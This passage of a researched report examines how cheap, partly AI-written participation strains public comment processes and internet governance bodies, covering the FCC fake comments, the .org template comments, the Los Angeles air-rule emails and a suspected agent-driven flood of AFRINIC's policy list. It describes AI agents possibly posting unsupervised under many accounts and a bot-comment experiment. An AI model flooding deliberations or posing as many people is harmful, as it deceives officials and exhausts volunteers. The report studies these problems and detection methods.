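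| One confirmed voter per member | Inside | Votes | AFRINIC, September 2025 | Produced a full board | No |
| Separate groups and community powers | Inside | Votes | Routine bylaw changes, 2026 | Untested in a dispute | No |
| ICANN's consent to a registry's sale | Inside | Money | .org, 2020 | Blocked the sale after outside pressure | No |
| Successor to ICP-2 | Inside | Votes and lawsuits | None | Not in force | No |
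| Court-appointed receiver and supervised election | Outside | Votes and lawsuits | AFRINIC, 2023–25 | Restored the board after two years | No |
| Attorney general | Outside | Money | .org, 2020 | Probably decisive | No |

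## What happened when public comments became cheap to produce?

ICANN's mailed PIN and the IETF's attendance rule worked partly because they were tedious to comply with, and public comment periods have almost no such hurdles. A US federal agency that wants to change a rule usually has to publish the proposal, let anyone comment and respond to the significant points. ICANN has a similar duty under its bylaws. Neither has to do what most commenters want. Even so, companies and campaigners have spent a lot of money making their side's comments look more numerous, and doing so has become cheaper over the past decade.

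### Half a dollar a comment

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules. These stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies for faster delivery. The FCC received a record of more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, investigated them and reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021).

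Most of the fake comments came from two sources. A campaign against net neutrality produced 8.5 million, and one college student who supported net neutrality sent 7.7 million, using software and invented names. Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021) reports that the campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress and got much of its money from three of the country's largest broadband companies.

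The paymaster was Broadband for America, a nonprofit that the industry funds. It spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents for each fake comment. As Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports, the money went to six lead generators, firms that collect people's contact details and sell them on. Law&Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* explains how the scheme was supposed to work:

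1. A website offered visitors a reward for their details, such as a discounted children's film or a free trial of a "male enhancement" product.
2. Next to the offer, visitors saw an invitation to join the campaign against net neutrality.
3. The lead generator recorded who had agreed, and a comment went to the FCC in each person's name.

This method was meant to supply nearly 80% of the comments, with the rest coming from online advertisements. Even if everyone had agreed, it would have been astroturfing, which is a campaign run by a small group and made to look like spontaneous public opinion. But the lead generators did not get people's agreement. One advertising firm claimed to have signed up more than 1.5 million people. According to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"*, the firm had copied about 1.4 million of the names from hacked records posted online in 2016. Most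 of the others came from its own work on an earlier FCC proceeding. One comment carried the name of a man who had been dead for seven years.

The funders wanted the comments to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, and do not seem to have expected them to persuade anybody. One executive, a former FCC chairman, wrote that Pai should be able to talk about how many comments supported him. This evidence of intent is unusually strong. The evidence that the comments changed the decision is much weaker, because Pai had proposed the repeal himself and the commission went ahead despite public doubts about the comments. They probably made it easier for him to defend a decision he already wanted.

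Three lead generators agreed in 2021 to pay a total of $4.4 million, and Insurance Journal (2023) reported settlements of $615,000 with three more. All six payments together slightly exceed the campaign's budget. The broadband companies and their lobbying firm paid no penalty because James found no evidence that they knew directly about the fraud, although she concluded that the organisers had ignored warning signs.

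Investigators needed four years to establish this, even though the case was unusually easy. Farrell and Schneier wrote in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* (2021) that the scheme was discovered because it was relatively crude. The texts reused stock phrases, and the names matched a leaked database. Farrell and Schneier warned that AI would soon write convincing comments in bulk without the repetition.

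### A template for .org

ICANN also received a flood of comments in 2019, but in this case nobody showed that the commenters were fake. ICANN's contract with the registry for .org had limited price rises to 10% a year. That March, ICANN proposed to renew the contract without the limit and asked for comments. It received more than 3,000, nearly all against the change, compared with one comment on the previous renewal, which had kept the limit.

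Most of the comments came through an online form that generated the text for the user to send. The Internet Commerce Association built the form. Its own comment, *Proposed Renewal of .org Registry Agreement* (2019), describes the association as a trade group whose members include investors in domain names. Investors who hold thousands of names for resale have a clear reason to want low renewal fees. But National Public Radio, the YMCA, the National Geographic Society and several other nonprofits also sent a joint letter, and so did a body that represents executives of more than 7,400 associations. They argued that the public trusted .org because charities had used it for decades, and that a charity could not easily move to another address if fees went up.

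ICANN's staff summarised these objections in June, then repeated almost word for word the reason they had given in March, that the change would bring .org into line with newer domains. On 30 June they signed the contract without the limit. In 2006, by contrast, ICANN had planned to remove the same kind of limit but put it back, at the board's direction, after receiving over 2,000 comments.

Namecheap, a company that sells domain names, asked ICANN to reconsider. ICANN's ombudsman, Herb Waye, advised against it and wrote that many of the comments were "more akin to spam", since people could fill them out and submit them electronically. Murphy (2019), in *.org price cap complaints more like "spam" says Ombudsman*, calls the comparison "eyebrow-raising". The association asked for an apology (Sekiewicz, in *ICA's Letter to ICANN's Ombudsman*). Readers of Murphy's article disagreed about the template.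 One thought ICANN could reasonably give automated comments less weight, and advised people to write their own. Another replied that the users had probably never commented at ICANN before, needed some help, and meant what they sent. A commenter on CircleID's *What Is the Purpose of ICANN's Comment Periods?* (2019) pointed out that ICANN could have asked owners of .org names what they thought.

ICANN's board turned Namecheap down in November. ICANN said that its staff had considered all 3,700 comments on .org and .info, which had undergone the same change, and that disagreeing with the comments did not make the process a "sham". That month the registry's owner also announced the sale of .org to an investment firm, which made the lack of a price limit matter more.

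Namecheap then used ICANN's independent review process, in which outside arbitrators decide whether ICANN has followed its own bylaws. The International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Final Declaration of the Independent Review Process Panel* (2022) accepts that most of the comments appeared to come from the template. The arbitrators gave this no weight against the objectors. They went through the main objections one at a time and looked for ICANN's answer to each:

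- The association had argued that letting owners lock in a price for ten years was poor protection, because nobody had to tell them about it. ICANN cited the ten-year option anyway and did not respond to the criticism.
- Commenters had said that older domains had a head start over newer ones and that changing address was expensive. ICANN recorded both points and answered neither.
- ICANN argued that it only had to explain its "core rationale". The arbitrators replied that the bylaws require "detailed explanations", and that these objections went to the heart of the rationale.

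The panel ruled that ICANN had broken its commitment to transparency and that its board, rather than its staff, should have made the decision. It explicitly did not decide whether .org needed a price limit, and the bylaws allowed it only to recommend remedies.

Namecheap gained little from this, and the commenters eventually got an explanation but no limit on prices. ICANN hired an economist, who found that .org's price had not risen in the four years since the limit was removed. Namecheap replied that the registry was probably waiting for the dispute to end. In November 2024 the board decided to leave the limit off and asked its chief executive to consider whether ICANN's comment procedures should be clearer (ICANN, 2024). *Namecheap loses attempt to bring back .org price caps* (Murphy, 2025) reports that a Californian court then refused to order ICANN into price talks. Namecheap has since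 dropped its remaining review case, according to cctld.ru's *Namecheap drops ICANN litigation*.

Early in 2020 ICANN consulted on letting the registry for .com raise its prices. Murphy (2020), in *9,000 people tell ICANN they don't want .com price increases*, counted nearly 9,000 comments. Almost 2,000 had the same subject line, a sign that they came from an association's form. He expected the other 7,000 to make the opposition harder to dismiss, but ICANN approved the change the following month. The people who used the form probably would not have done better by writing their own comments.

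### Machine-written comments under test

By then a student had shown that a program could write the comments too. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes an experiment Weiss ran in 2019 while at Harvard. He trained GPT-2, an early language model, on real comments, then used it to generate new ones about a proposed change to Medicaid, the American health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Each comment was newly written, so searching for repeated text would not have exposed them. He submitted 1,001 of them to a federal website and stopped when they made up more than half of all the comments, which totalled 1,810 by the end. The website blocked one of the internet addresses he was using but kept accepting comments from the others. Weiss then told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments.

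He also tested whether people could tell the bot's comments from real ones. He showed 26 comments, some of each kind, to 108 people who had passed a short test of their ability to recognise automated text. They classified 49% correctly, about what they would have got by guessing (Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs*, 2019). His participants were ordinary survey respondents. An official who had read a thousand comments on Medicaid might have done better, but only after suspecting that some of them were automated.

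In *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023), the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner report sending about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 US state legislators in 2020. The emails took positions on six policy issues. Students had written some, and GPT-3, the successor to Weiss's model, had written the rest. Kreps and Kriner counted the replies, reasoning that a legislator's office would be less likely to answer a message it thought was fake. On three issues the difference in reply rates was not statistically significant. On the other three, legislators answered GPT-3's emails about two percentage points less often on average. A reply is only indirect evidence that an office believed a message was real, since a busy office may send a standard answer to anything. However, the similar reply rates do show that an automated message could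 use up almost as much of a legislator's attention as a student's.

Models have improved greatly since then, and recognizing their writing now depends more on who is reading. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then say which was human. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular kind of person, participants picked it over the real human 73% of the time. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) reached a more encouraging result in *People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks Are Accurate and Robust Detectors of AI-Generated Text*. They gave 300 articles to five people who regularly used language models to write, and the group's majority vote was wrong about only one.

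These results are compatible. Heavy users had learned the models' characteristic words and sentence patterns, and an article contains plenty of both. A three-sentence email to an air-quality board contains few, and the board's staff cannot have five experts read each of 20,000 emails. Even if the staff recognised a model's prose, they would not know whether a real person had asked for it.

### Twenty thousand emails in Los Angeles

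The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 its board considered two rules to phase down gas heaters. The rules would have set manufacturers a target for electric models of 30% of sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and charged them a fee of $50 to $500 on each gas appliance. District staff estimated that the cleaner air would prevent about 2,500 deaths and save $25 billion in health costs by 2053.

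The board received more than 20,000 comments against these rules, compared with fewer than ten on most agenda items, and in June it voted them down, 7 to 5. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, journalists later learned that a public affairs consultant had hired CiviClick, a company that has marketed itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. The consultant is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility. That does not establish that the utility paid, and CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney* (2026) describes the funder as unknown.

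In a sponsored article in a trade magazine that August, the consultant said that CiviClick had guaranteed a certain number of emails, met its targets early in both rounds, and "made the ultimate difference". Such a guarantee is a warning sign, because the lead generators in the FCC case also had targets, and met them by using real people's names without their consent. The guarantee does not prove that CiviClick did the same.

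The emails' language and metadata made the district's staff suspicious. One email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several that appeared to be from different people came from a single CiviClick address, though this could be normal for a platform that sends messages on its users' behalf. Staff then contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails. Of the five who replied, two had sent the emails and three knew nothing about them.

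Advocates for the rules have emphasized the three disowned emails. But even if the five replies were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of disowned emails would run from about 15% to 95%. They were probably not a random sample, because people who have just learned that somebody used their name have more reason to answer. If such people were three and a half times as likely to reply, we would expect three disowned emails out of five even if only 30% of the emails were fake. The district concluded that it could not tell. It could have contacted more people, by phone or post as well as by email, and in March 2026 its executive officer said it was considering a "more aggressive" check.

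The extent of AI involvement is also uncertain. The Los Angeles Times, which first reported the story, initially suggested that CiviClick had used AI to generate the emails. CiviClick's chief executive denied using it in this campaign but confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. A Sierra Club campaigner who supported the rules said he was highly sceptical of the denial. Advocates had asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, but neither had opened a formal investigation when Takemura wrote.

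The Los Angeles Times also concluded that the emails "almost certainly" influenced the board. This is plausible and consistent with the consultant's boast, but he was advertising his services. The district would not say whether the campaign had swayed anyone (Government Technology). Two members would have had to change sides for the rules to pass. Mayors lobbied by the gas utility and its allies had also written letters, testified and passed resolutions against the rules, which may have mattered more to a board made up largely of local politicians. The board sent the proposals back to a committee, so it may yet adopt some version of them.

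Similar complaints have come from North Carolina, where two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, from a campaign involving CiviClick, and found that the supposed senders didn't know what the commissioners were talking about. In early 2026 the San Francisco Chronicle reported that ten people denied sending emails in 2025 opposing Bay Area air-quality rules. The firm behind that campaign, Speak4, also advertises its use of AI, but nobody has shown that AI wrote the emails. In all three places the clearest evidence of wrongdoing is that people disowned messages sent in their names, and a campaign could send such messages without AI.

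### Fake support and real people

Officials who receive a flood of comments can make the mistake of counting support that does not exist, or the opposite mistake of dismissing real people because their comments look mass-produced. If nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments in the FCC's docket were fake, no total drawn from them could be a useful measure of public opinion. ICANN's ombudsman made the second mistake when he compared the .org comments to spam. A template comment contains little information beyond the sender's position, but a real person still has to decide to send it. Petition signatures also share one text, and few people would call them spam.

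A public body that tries not to count inauthentic comments is more likely to ignore genuine ones, and the reverse is also true. The South Coast file from May 2025 contains short, individually worded objections alongside the mass campaign. One person thought the electricity grid could not cope, and another called the rules a hardship (South Coast AQMD, 2025). Even in the mass campaign, two of the five people who replied had meant what they sent. If the board had thrown out everything sent through CiviClick, it would have ignored those two people. If it took the 20,000 comments as a measure of public opposition, it may have mistaken the output of a consultant's campaign for public opinion.

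A body can avoid much of this by weighing arguments instead of counting comments. Three thousand copies of one objection need only one answer, so ICANN could have answered the template in a paragraph without deciding who was sincere. The arbitrators in Namecheap's case used essentially that standard, which is close to the IETF's rule of rough consensus. Weighing only arguments does not suit every decision. If a board wants to know whether households can afford a new heater, the number of people who say they can't is relevant, and elected board members will notice it whether or not the procedure requires them to.

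Language models make the method harder to use because they can vary the wording that makes a template easy to recognise. Murphy could identify the association's comments on .com by their subject line. A campaign that uses AI to rewrite each message removes that clue and may add new arguments, some of them false, that someone has to read. A personalised email from a real supporter then looks just like one from an invented person, so staff cannot safely count or discard such emails.

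Staff also cannot solve this by rejecting comments that seem to be written by a model, because many people now use AI to write to the authorities about their own problems. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang, Codreanu and colleagues, 2025) estimated that by late 2024 models had written or heavily edited about 18% of the text in complaints to the US consumer finance regulator. Most of the people who complained presumably did have a dispute with their bank. The South Coast district has instead considered requiring every commenter to pass a check that they are human (Planning Magazine). That would stop a bot from submitting comments by itself, but it would not reveal whether a real person was using somebody else's name.

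## What has AI-written participation done to internet bodies so far?

Public agencies collect comments for a fixed period, but the address registries and the IETF debate their rules on mailing lists that are always open. In May 2026, *Adherence to AFRINIC Code of Conduct* (Ngundi and Da Costa, 2026) announced that AFRINIC's policy process was resuming after four inactive years. Two months later, AFRINIC's policy list filled with messages that many participants thought AI had written.

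### A rule about names

The proposal that drew the messages was a minor one. Every network that takes part in internet routing has a number, which a registry assigns. Operators also publish AS-SETs in public routing databases. These are named lists of networks, and a provider uses them to filter what its customers send:

1. The provider looks up the AS-SET that its customer has published.
2. Software expands the name into a list of networks and their addresses.
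3. The provider's routers accept routes to those addresses from the customer and reject the rest.

The second step can go wrong because several organisations run such databases, and none can be sure that a new name is unused elsewhere. Bensley (2026) explains in *Require newly created AS-SETs to have hierarchical names* that when two lists share a name, the software may fetch the wrong one, which lets bad routes through, or an empty one, which can cut a network off. For example, Google keeps its official AS-GOOGLE list in one database, but RIPE's database has an empty list with the same name.

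Bensley, who works for the network company Inter.link, wanted every new list in AFRINIC's database to have a name that begins with its creator's network number, such as AS64500:AS-CUSTOMERS. Only the holder of that number could create the name, so nobody else could take it. Bensley (2025) wrote in *Hierarchical AS-SET names* that RIPE, APNIC and LACNIC already enforced this by spring 2025. ARIN asked its community about the same change in *ACSP Consultation 2025.1* (2025) and later adopted it.

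AFRINIC's policy working group reached rough consensus on the proposal at a meeting in Nairobi on 24 June 2026. Last call ran from 16 to 31 July.

### A hundred posts from nineteen objectors

The objections began on 17 July. AFRINIC's *Ratification Report for the Policy Proposal, Hierarchical Names for New AS-SETs* (2026), which the working group's two co-chairs wrote, groups them by theme. Fourteen participants argued within four days that a registry should only keep records and protect uniqueness, and that this proposal went further without showing that anything had failed. Nine objected that the new names would prove who created a list but not that its contents were accurate. That is true, but Bensley was only trying to stop names from colliding.

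Some of the objections were reasonable. One objector asked what a binding policy would achieve that a simple operational change, discussed openly with the community, would not. The co-chairs answered that AFRINIC's bylaws let the group make such policies and that each registry chooses its own method. Their answer did little to show that the group needed a policy, only that it was allowed to write one.

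On 21 July, PDWG co-chair El-Nakhal (2026) complained in *PDWG Co-Chairs communication regarding observed behavior on AFPUB-2026-ASN-001-DRAFT02* that duplicate objections and pushback against every post had flooded the list. He reminded everyone that the number of opponents does not count toward consensus, and asked objectors to raise only new points and explain why they had not raised them earlier. He wrote that subscribers, chairs and staff had to read every post, and threatened "administrative measures" if the duplicates continued.

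The list's archive numbers its messages in order, which makes the size of the flood easy to estimate. The figures below are the differences between the numbers of five messages: a post of 24 June, the notice that opened last call, El-Nakhal's complaint, the closing reminder and a notice of 12 August. They include messages on every topic.

| Period in 2026 | Messages | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
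| 24 June to 16 July | 74 | 3 |
| 16 July to 21 July | 233 | 50 |
| 21 July to 31 July | 215 | 21 |
| 31 July to 12 August | 32 | 3 |

The co-chairs counted 101 posts from 19 objectors, under a quarter of the 448 messages in the last-call period. Another 63 messages were a separate argument about whether AI had written the objections. The rest included supporters' replies and discussion of other proposals. At two minutes a message, a subscriber would have needed about 15 hours to read everything, and would have spent a good part of that time on arguments about the flood of objections.

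After El-Nakhal's complaint the objections became more specific. Between 27 and 30 July several of the same accounts asked what would happen to a list when its network number changed hands, and whether someone could register attractive old-style names before the cut-off and repurpose them later. They also noticed that the proposal's text said exceptions "MUST be allowed", whereas AFRINIC's staff had suggested that they "may be granted where necessary". The co-chairs confirmed that the stronger wording would stand. For the question about old-style names, they recorded only that a supporter had answered it on the mailing list.

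El-Nakhal asked roughly what Resnick's chair asked the hundred recruits, but he got new objections within a week instead of silence. The objectors may have studied the proposal, but someone could equally have pasted his message into a language model. A chair can no longer infer much from a participant's ability to give a technical reason, although the reason itself may be a good one.

### Were they bots?

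Participants were already arguing about AI authorship on 19 July, when Mark Elkins, who supported removing AI agents from the list, told one of them to "Please delete yourself". In *AI usage in RPD*, Noah (2026) replied that he had reread the long, repetitive objections and thought Elkins was right. Ben Roberts, an AFRINIC director, became the most persistent accuser. On 24 July he described a "co-ordinated Astroturfing attack" by many anonymous Gmail accounts that posted near-identical essays and backed one another up. He had seen no "proof of life" from them, not even small talk. He thought it very probable that AI agents controlled the accounts, perhaps a single agent running several through OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model operate a computer.

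Roberts was making two accusations at once, and the evidence for them differs. Paragraphs that recur word for word across accounts are good evidence of coordination. Oaiya (2026), a participant from a West and Central African research network, also saw "clear evidence of coordinated submissions". But several arrangements could have produced the same emails:

- Many real people may have shared a set of arguments and each used AI to write them up. That would be a campaign of AI-assisted participation, in which a person takes part and uses AI to read, translate or draft.
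- A few people may have run many accounts. This is a Sybil attack, which means gaining weight in a system by controlling many identities that appear to be separate people.
- AI agents may have posted without anyone reviewing each message, which is autonomous participation.

Flat prose without pleasantries fits all of these. One exchange on 19 July looks a little worse for the objectors. Saul Stein, who supported the proposal, asked one objector why the same email had arrived twice within seven minutes. The objector answered that the two emails served different purposes. A few minutes later, a different account told Stein that the duplicate was a posting mistake. Someone running several accounts could make this mistake, but so could an ally who answered too quickly for someone else.

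Other details suggest that some of the objectors were real people. One of the 19, in a message full of spelling mistakes, backed a call to pause AI-generated posts and doubted that AI could meet the standard of originality expected of written work. An agent could have written that message, but it would have been an odd instruction to give. The 19 may well have been a mix of people and agents.

Roberts hedged later on 24 July, calling the campaign "possibly (highly likely)" the work of fully automated bots. Neither his messages that day nor the ratification report names an organiser. The co-chairs did not decide whether the accounts were automated. El-Nakhal, also on 24 July, suggested only a "concerted approach" and possibly an AI tool. He added that something similar had happened more slowly on a technical policy in 2020. Language models were hardly in general use then, so flooding AFRINIC's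 list evidently did not require them.

### Conduct or tools?

The objectors who answered the accusation mostly defended the use of AI. One compared it to asking a colleague to proofread a draft and said the group should judge whether the reasoning was correct. Another conceded that excessive posting can overwhelm a list however people write the messages, but wanted moderators to regulate harmful conduct rather than the technology. The same objector warned against treating an automated campaign as an established fact. According to the co-chairs, eleven participants made points of this kind between 18 and 20 July. The co-chairs recorded these points as outside the policy question.

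Their opponents agreed with more of this than the tone of the thread suggests. Roberts said nobody seemed to object to people drafting with AI, and that he and others had used Claude, Anthropic's model, to analyse the list. El-Nakhal accepted AI for summarising and proofreading, since the list works in English and many participants are not native speakers. The two sides still disagreed about messages with no person behind them. Roberts wanted to restrict the list to humans.

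Mike Burns, who works for an address-trading firm, took the opposite view. In *RPD Digest, Vol 222, Issue 92*, Burns (2026) said that moderators should stop anyone who swamps the list but that participants should otherwise treat an AI-written argument like any other. He argued that treating it differently would be ad hominem, because it would judge the speaker instead of the argument. A few days later he said he did not care whether Claude or ChatGPT was posting, and suggested giving them a seat at the table. Noah asked him how many valid arguments the week had produced.

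Lu Heng, whose company Cloud Innovation has fought AFRINIC in court for years, made the most ambitious case for accepting AI-written posts. Nothing in these messages connects him or any company to the suspected accounts, and his commenting on the controversy is not evidence that he caused it. Lu argued that moderators should target duplication, flooding, irrelevance and unsupported claims, whether a person or a machine wrote them. He also argued that humans have no principled claim to a monopoly on argument once machines can compare, organise and summarise arguments competently. He wrote that a list reserved for humans tends to come under the control of a small clique that decides whose language and identity count. He uses the term "mandate laundering" for the way the clique then presents its control of procedure as authority over substance.

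Lu's first point is close to the rule the co-chairs applied. Burns and Lu are also right that a proof or a piece of code is no worse for having come from a machine, but much of what people say in address policy is testimony. Someone who reports that a name collision broke their filters, or that a new rule would be costly to follow, is asking others to rely on their experience, so it matters whether they run a network. The objection that nobody had shown an operational need was partly testimony, so it would have carried more weight from 14 network engineers than from 14 accounts whose owners nobody knew.

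The duty to answer objections also creates a problem. If agents can raise unlimited objections and the group must treat each one like a person's, a few volunteers will spend their free time replying to agents. Machines could help sort the objections, as Lu proposed, but the group would still have to decide which ones deserve a human answer.

His complaint about cliques still has some merit. Elkins was willing to tell a correspondent to delete themselves because of their prose. El-Nakhal said policy meetings let the group match faces to email addresses, which reassures regulars but does little for a newcomer who cannot travel. If even a few of the 19 were ordinary people writing in their second or third language, they got a poor welcome on the list.

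### Driving people away

Most of the accusers assumed that the campaign was meant to look like widespread dissent. Mike Silber, whom AFRINIC's board chose a month later as its next chief executive, thought that this might be too simple. In an exchange with Burns (2026), he asked whether it could be a sophisticated campaign to drown out others, so that list members would unsubscribe or withdraw in frustration. That would "hollow out" the useful contributions and capture the process. He offered no evidence about anyone's motives, and he did not object to AI-written positions as such.

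His idea matters because rough consensus offers no protection against flooding, which means sending so many contributions that others cannot read them or stop taking part. Flooding can exhaust a group without persuading anybody. There were signs of this in July. Roberts said the volume had caused people to switch off, and Stein announced that he had not read the "bombardment", had noticed copied objections in it, and therefore fully supported the proposal.

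Stein's reaction suggests that the flood damaged the objectors' own cause. It also damaged the discussion, since a participant who skips all the messages will miss the useful point about exceptions. However, the co-chairs reported that the people who had supported the proposal before last call repeated their support. Afterwards, the list returned to about three messages a day, its rate before the flood, but that doesn't show how many subscribers had left or stopped reading.

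### After July

The co-chairs judged that they had dealt with every objection and recommended the proposal in August. They considered the substance of each argument and gave no weight to how many people had made it or who had written the posts. AFRINIC's board ratified the policy on 25 September 2026. Nobody captured this decision, and judged on the outcome alone, rough consensus worked. The objections led to a clearer statement about exceptions and a long written reply, but they also gave the co-chairs a lot of extra work over a naming rule that the other four registries already had.

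The proposal was an odd target for an expensive campaign, because hardly anyone stood to gain or lose much from it. But if AI wrote most of the messages, the campaign may have cost almost nothing, and an organiser would not need a valuable target. The campaign may also have been a sincere protest against registries doing too much. Either way, volunteers can no longer assume that dull proposals won't attract campaigns.

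The rules have changed less than one might have expected from the arguments. On 23 July, Ojedeji (2026) hoped that AFRINIC would soon update its code of conduct so that the co-chair could act, but AFRINIC does not appear to have amended the code since. The ratification report mentions no sanctions against any account. AFRINIC's *PDP Working Group (WG) Guidelines and Procedures*, a proposal about how the working group runs, reached a second draft on 7 October and was still under discussion. AFRINIC put six draft policies before its November meeting in Cape Town, including some about the policy process itself.

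### The argument spreads to ARIN and the W3C

Burns expected other registries to face the same question, and on 23 July he raised it on ARIN's policy list in *Slow summer* (Burns, 2026). He asked whether the community should let an AI post directly, or perhaps call on one when it wanted an answer. The first reply said that no AI should post in a human discussion, though people could use it to polish text that they reviewed and sent themselves. Another participant asked Burns whether he would invite the AFRINIC posters to defend their views. ARIN's list has opinions about AI participation but has had no comparable flood. Noah, who also follows the RIPE and APNIC lists, said that he had not seen such behaviour on any of the three.

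In April 2026, an openly autonomous agent called Morrow posted technical replies on the mailing list of the W3C's Credentials Community Group, which works on digital credentials and identity. A discussion there about language models and agents drew more than forty messages in under two weeks, and another thread was titled "The Slopification of the CCG". These details are second-hand, as they come from *Directional Judgement and Computational Synthesis* (Dorn, 2026), an essay that a language model wrote after Dorn asked it to review the discussion.

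Dorn's essay is more useful as an example of the problem than as a description of it. He published his prompt, which runs to fewer than 150 words and ends by asking the model to surprise him. The model produced more than 2,000 words, which he sent to the whole list. One person would need about eight minutes to read them, so a hundred readers would spend more than thirteen hours in total. Dorn was open about all this, called himself the "steward" of the ideas and offered to discuss them. His honesty made the essay easier to judge but didn't reduce the time needed to read it.

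### "AI slop" at the IETF

By February 2026, IETF participants were complaining about the same imbalance. On the IETF's general list, Nick Hilliard described emails in a couple of working groups that were badly thought through and appeared to be pasted from a language model. When others pointed out the errors, they got peculiarly polite replies that either accepted the correction or denied that anything was wrong. Hilliard welcomed AI as a way over the language barrier, but he worried that specialists would eventually burn out from having to read and think about replies that a model can produce in seconds.

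Moriarty (2026) recognised the pattern from her teaching. She tells students she cannot be the first person to read their assignments, because checking an AI-written one usually takes her much longer than the student spent producing it.

The thread grew to more than 80 messages, many of them about whether authors should have to disclose their use of AI. In *AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups*, Levine (2026) expected the people submitting the worst drafts to lie, either because their English was too poor to understand the rule or because they had bad incentives, such as an employer that pays a bonus for each RFC. Such bonuses already rewarded volume when engineers wrote every draft by hand. With AI, a company needs far less engineering time to produce the same number of drafts, and the burden falls on the working group's reviewers.

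By July the complaint was the subject of a talk at the IETF's meeting in Vienna, *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation*, by Nottingham, a veteran of the IETF's work on the web. The talk begins with the benefits of AI, such as catching up on a long discussion, testing a proposal against other people's stated views, and translating in both directions. It then lists the problems. AI-generated drafts are flooding groups. Participants send long AI-assisted messages, and some bots appear to be taking part with little or no supervision. People also increasingly rely on language models to tell them what a group has decided.

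His most worrying point is that writing a draft or following a list for months is now weaker evidence that somebody is serious. Chairs rely on such evidence, as Salowey did when he discounted the newcomers in the dispute over web encryption. A patient organiser could use a model to build plausible posting histories for several accounts so that chairs would take them seriously. Nobody has shown that this has happened.

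Nottingham concludes that "the IETF's openness may be a vulnerability", because the IETF's authority rests on a pool of real experts, who may take their work elsewhere if it becomes "a circus". He also asked whether it is disruptive to have a model argue a position on a mailing list by itself, and whether it is harassment to say that you are ignoring a participant because you think they are a machine. The IETF had not settled either question. AFRINIC's subscribers faced both that same month.

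### Flooded groups, unchanged drafts

Jiménez (2026), in *Measuring AI authorship of IETF drafts*, tried to put numbers on the problem. Jiménez, an engineer at Ericsson, examined 1,473 Internet-Drafts from January to April 2026. His method has two stages:

1. A program takes an excerpt of about 2,000 to 3,000 tokens (word fragments) from each draft and calculates statistics on its style, such as the density of filler phrases, the average word length and the variety of the vocabulary.
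2. Four language models receive the excerpt and the statistics. They rate the prose from 0 to 10 on uniformity, hedging, specificity, depth and originality, and their ratings feed a joint verdict of "clear", "review" or "flagged".

He found a limited amount of prose that looked machine-written. It did not seem to be growing, though he cautioned that it was early to say. The current version costs about 3.5 cents a draft, or around $51 to scan a set of this size, but he used different models for the January to April snapshot.

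The method has weaknesses, most of which Jiménez acknowledges. Each statistic is weak alone, and the best has a correlation of 0.46 with the AI signal, which amounts to about a fifth of the variation. Formal technical prose and the English of people who learned it as a second language can both look machine-made. Jiménez tuned the models to presume that a human wrote the text, and he thinks the results are now too lenient. Scores by working group mostly reflect subject matter, so they are useless as estimates of how much AI each group uses. The median was 56% for a group with abstract, framework-level drafts and 12% for a group that specifies a compact data format.

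The flat trend also offers limited reassurance, because it covers only four months and starts in January 2026, when AI writing was already common. If authors had adopted the tools in 2024 or 2025, the rise would have happened before the series began. Jiménez suspects that authors increasingly use AI but edit the results before submission, and careful editing would remove much of what his program detects.

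Nottingham and Jiménez can both be right, because Jiménez measured the style of drafts, while Nottingham was talking mainly about volume and behaviour. A group might go from ten drafts a month, two of them machine-like, to thirty, six of them machine-like. The share would still be a fifth, so Jiménez would report no change, but the group's reviewers would have three times as much to read. A few groups could also be overwhelmed without moving the average for the whole IETF.

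The larger gap is emails, because Jiménez's program reads only drafts. Hilliard's complaint and nearly everything that happened at AFRINIC concerned emails. People have much more reason to tidy up a draft, which will stay in the IETF's records under their name, than a reply to a mailing list.

Nottingham's slides contain no counts, so his claim that drafts are flooding groups rests on his and his colleagues' experience. Monthly figures for new drafts and for messages per participant, starting before 2023, would test it, and the data is in the IETF's public archives. The complaint about the reading burden is credible because many experienced participants make it independently, but nobody yet knows how much that burden has grown.

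## Does cheaper participation favour large actors or newcomers?

Language models have made it cheaper to write to an internet body, both for an engineer who struggles with English and for a company that wants to pose as a hundred engineers. The examples below use simple arithmetic to help show which of them gains more. Their budgets, prices and times are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

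### Reading takes longer than writing

Suppose a good message to a mailing list takes three hours to write and ten minutes to read, and fifty people read it. Together they spend 500 minutes on it, so each hour of writing uses about 2.8 hours of other people's time. If a language model cuts the writing to three minutes, an hour of writing produces twenty messages, which take the fifty readers a combined 167 hours to read.

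An hour of writing creates *N* × *r* / *w* hours of reading, where *N* is the number of readers, *r* is the time each needs to read a message and *w* is the time it takes to write one. In this example, AI has cut *w* by a factor of 60. To restore the old balance, it would have to cut *r* by the same factor, to ten seconds per message. If AI summaries cut reading time from ten minutes to one, an hour of writing still creates 17 hours of reading, six times as much as before AI.

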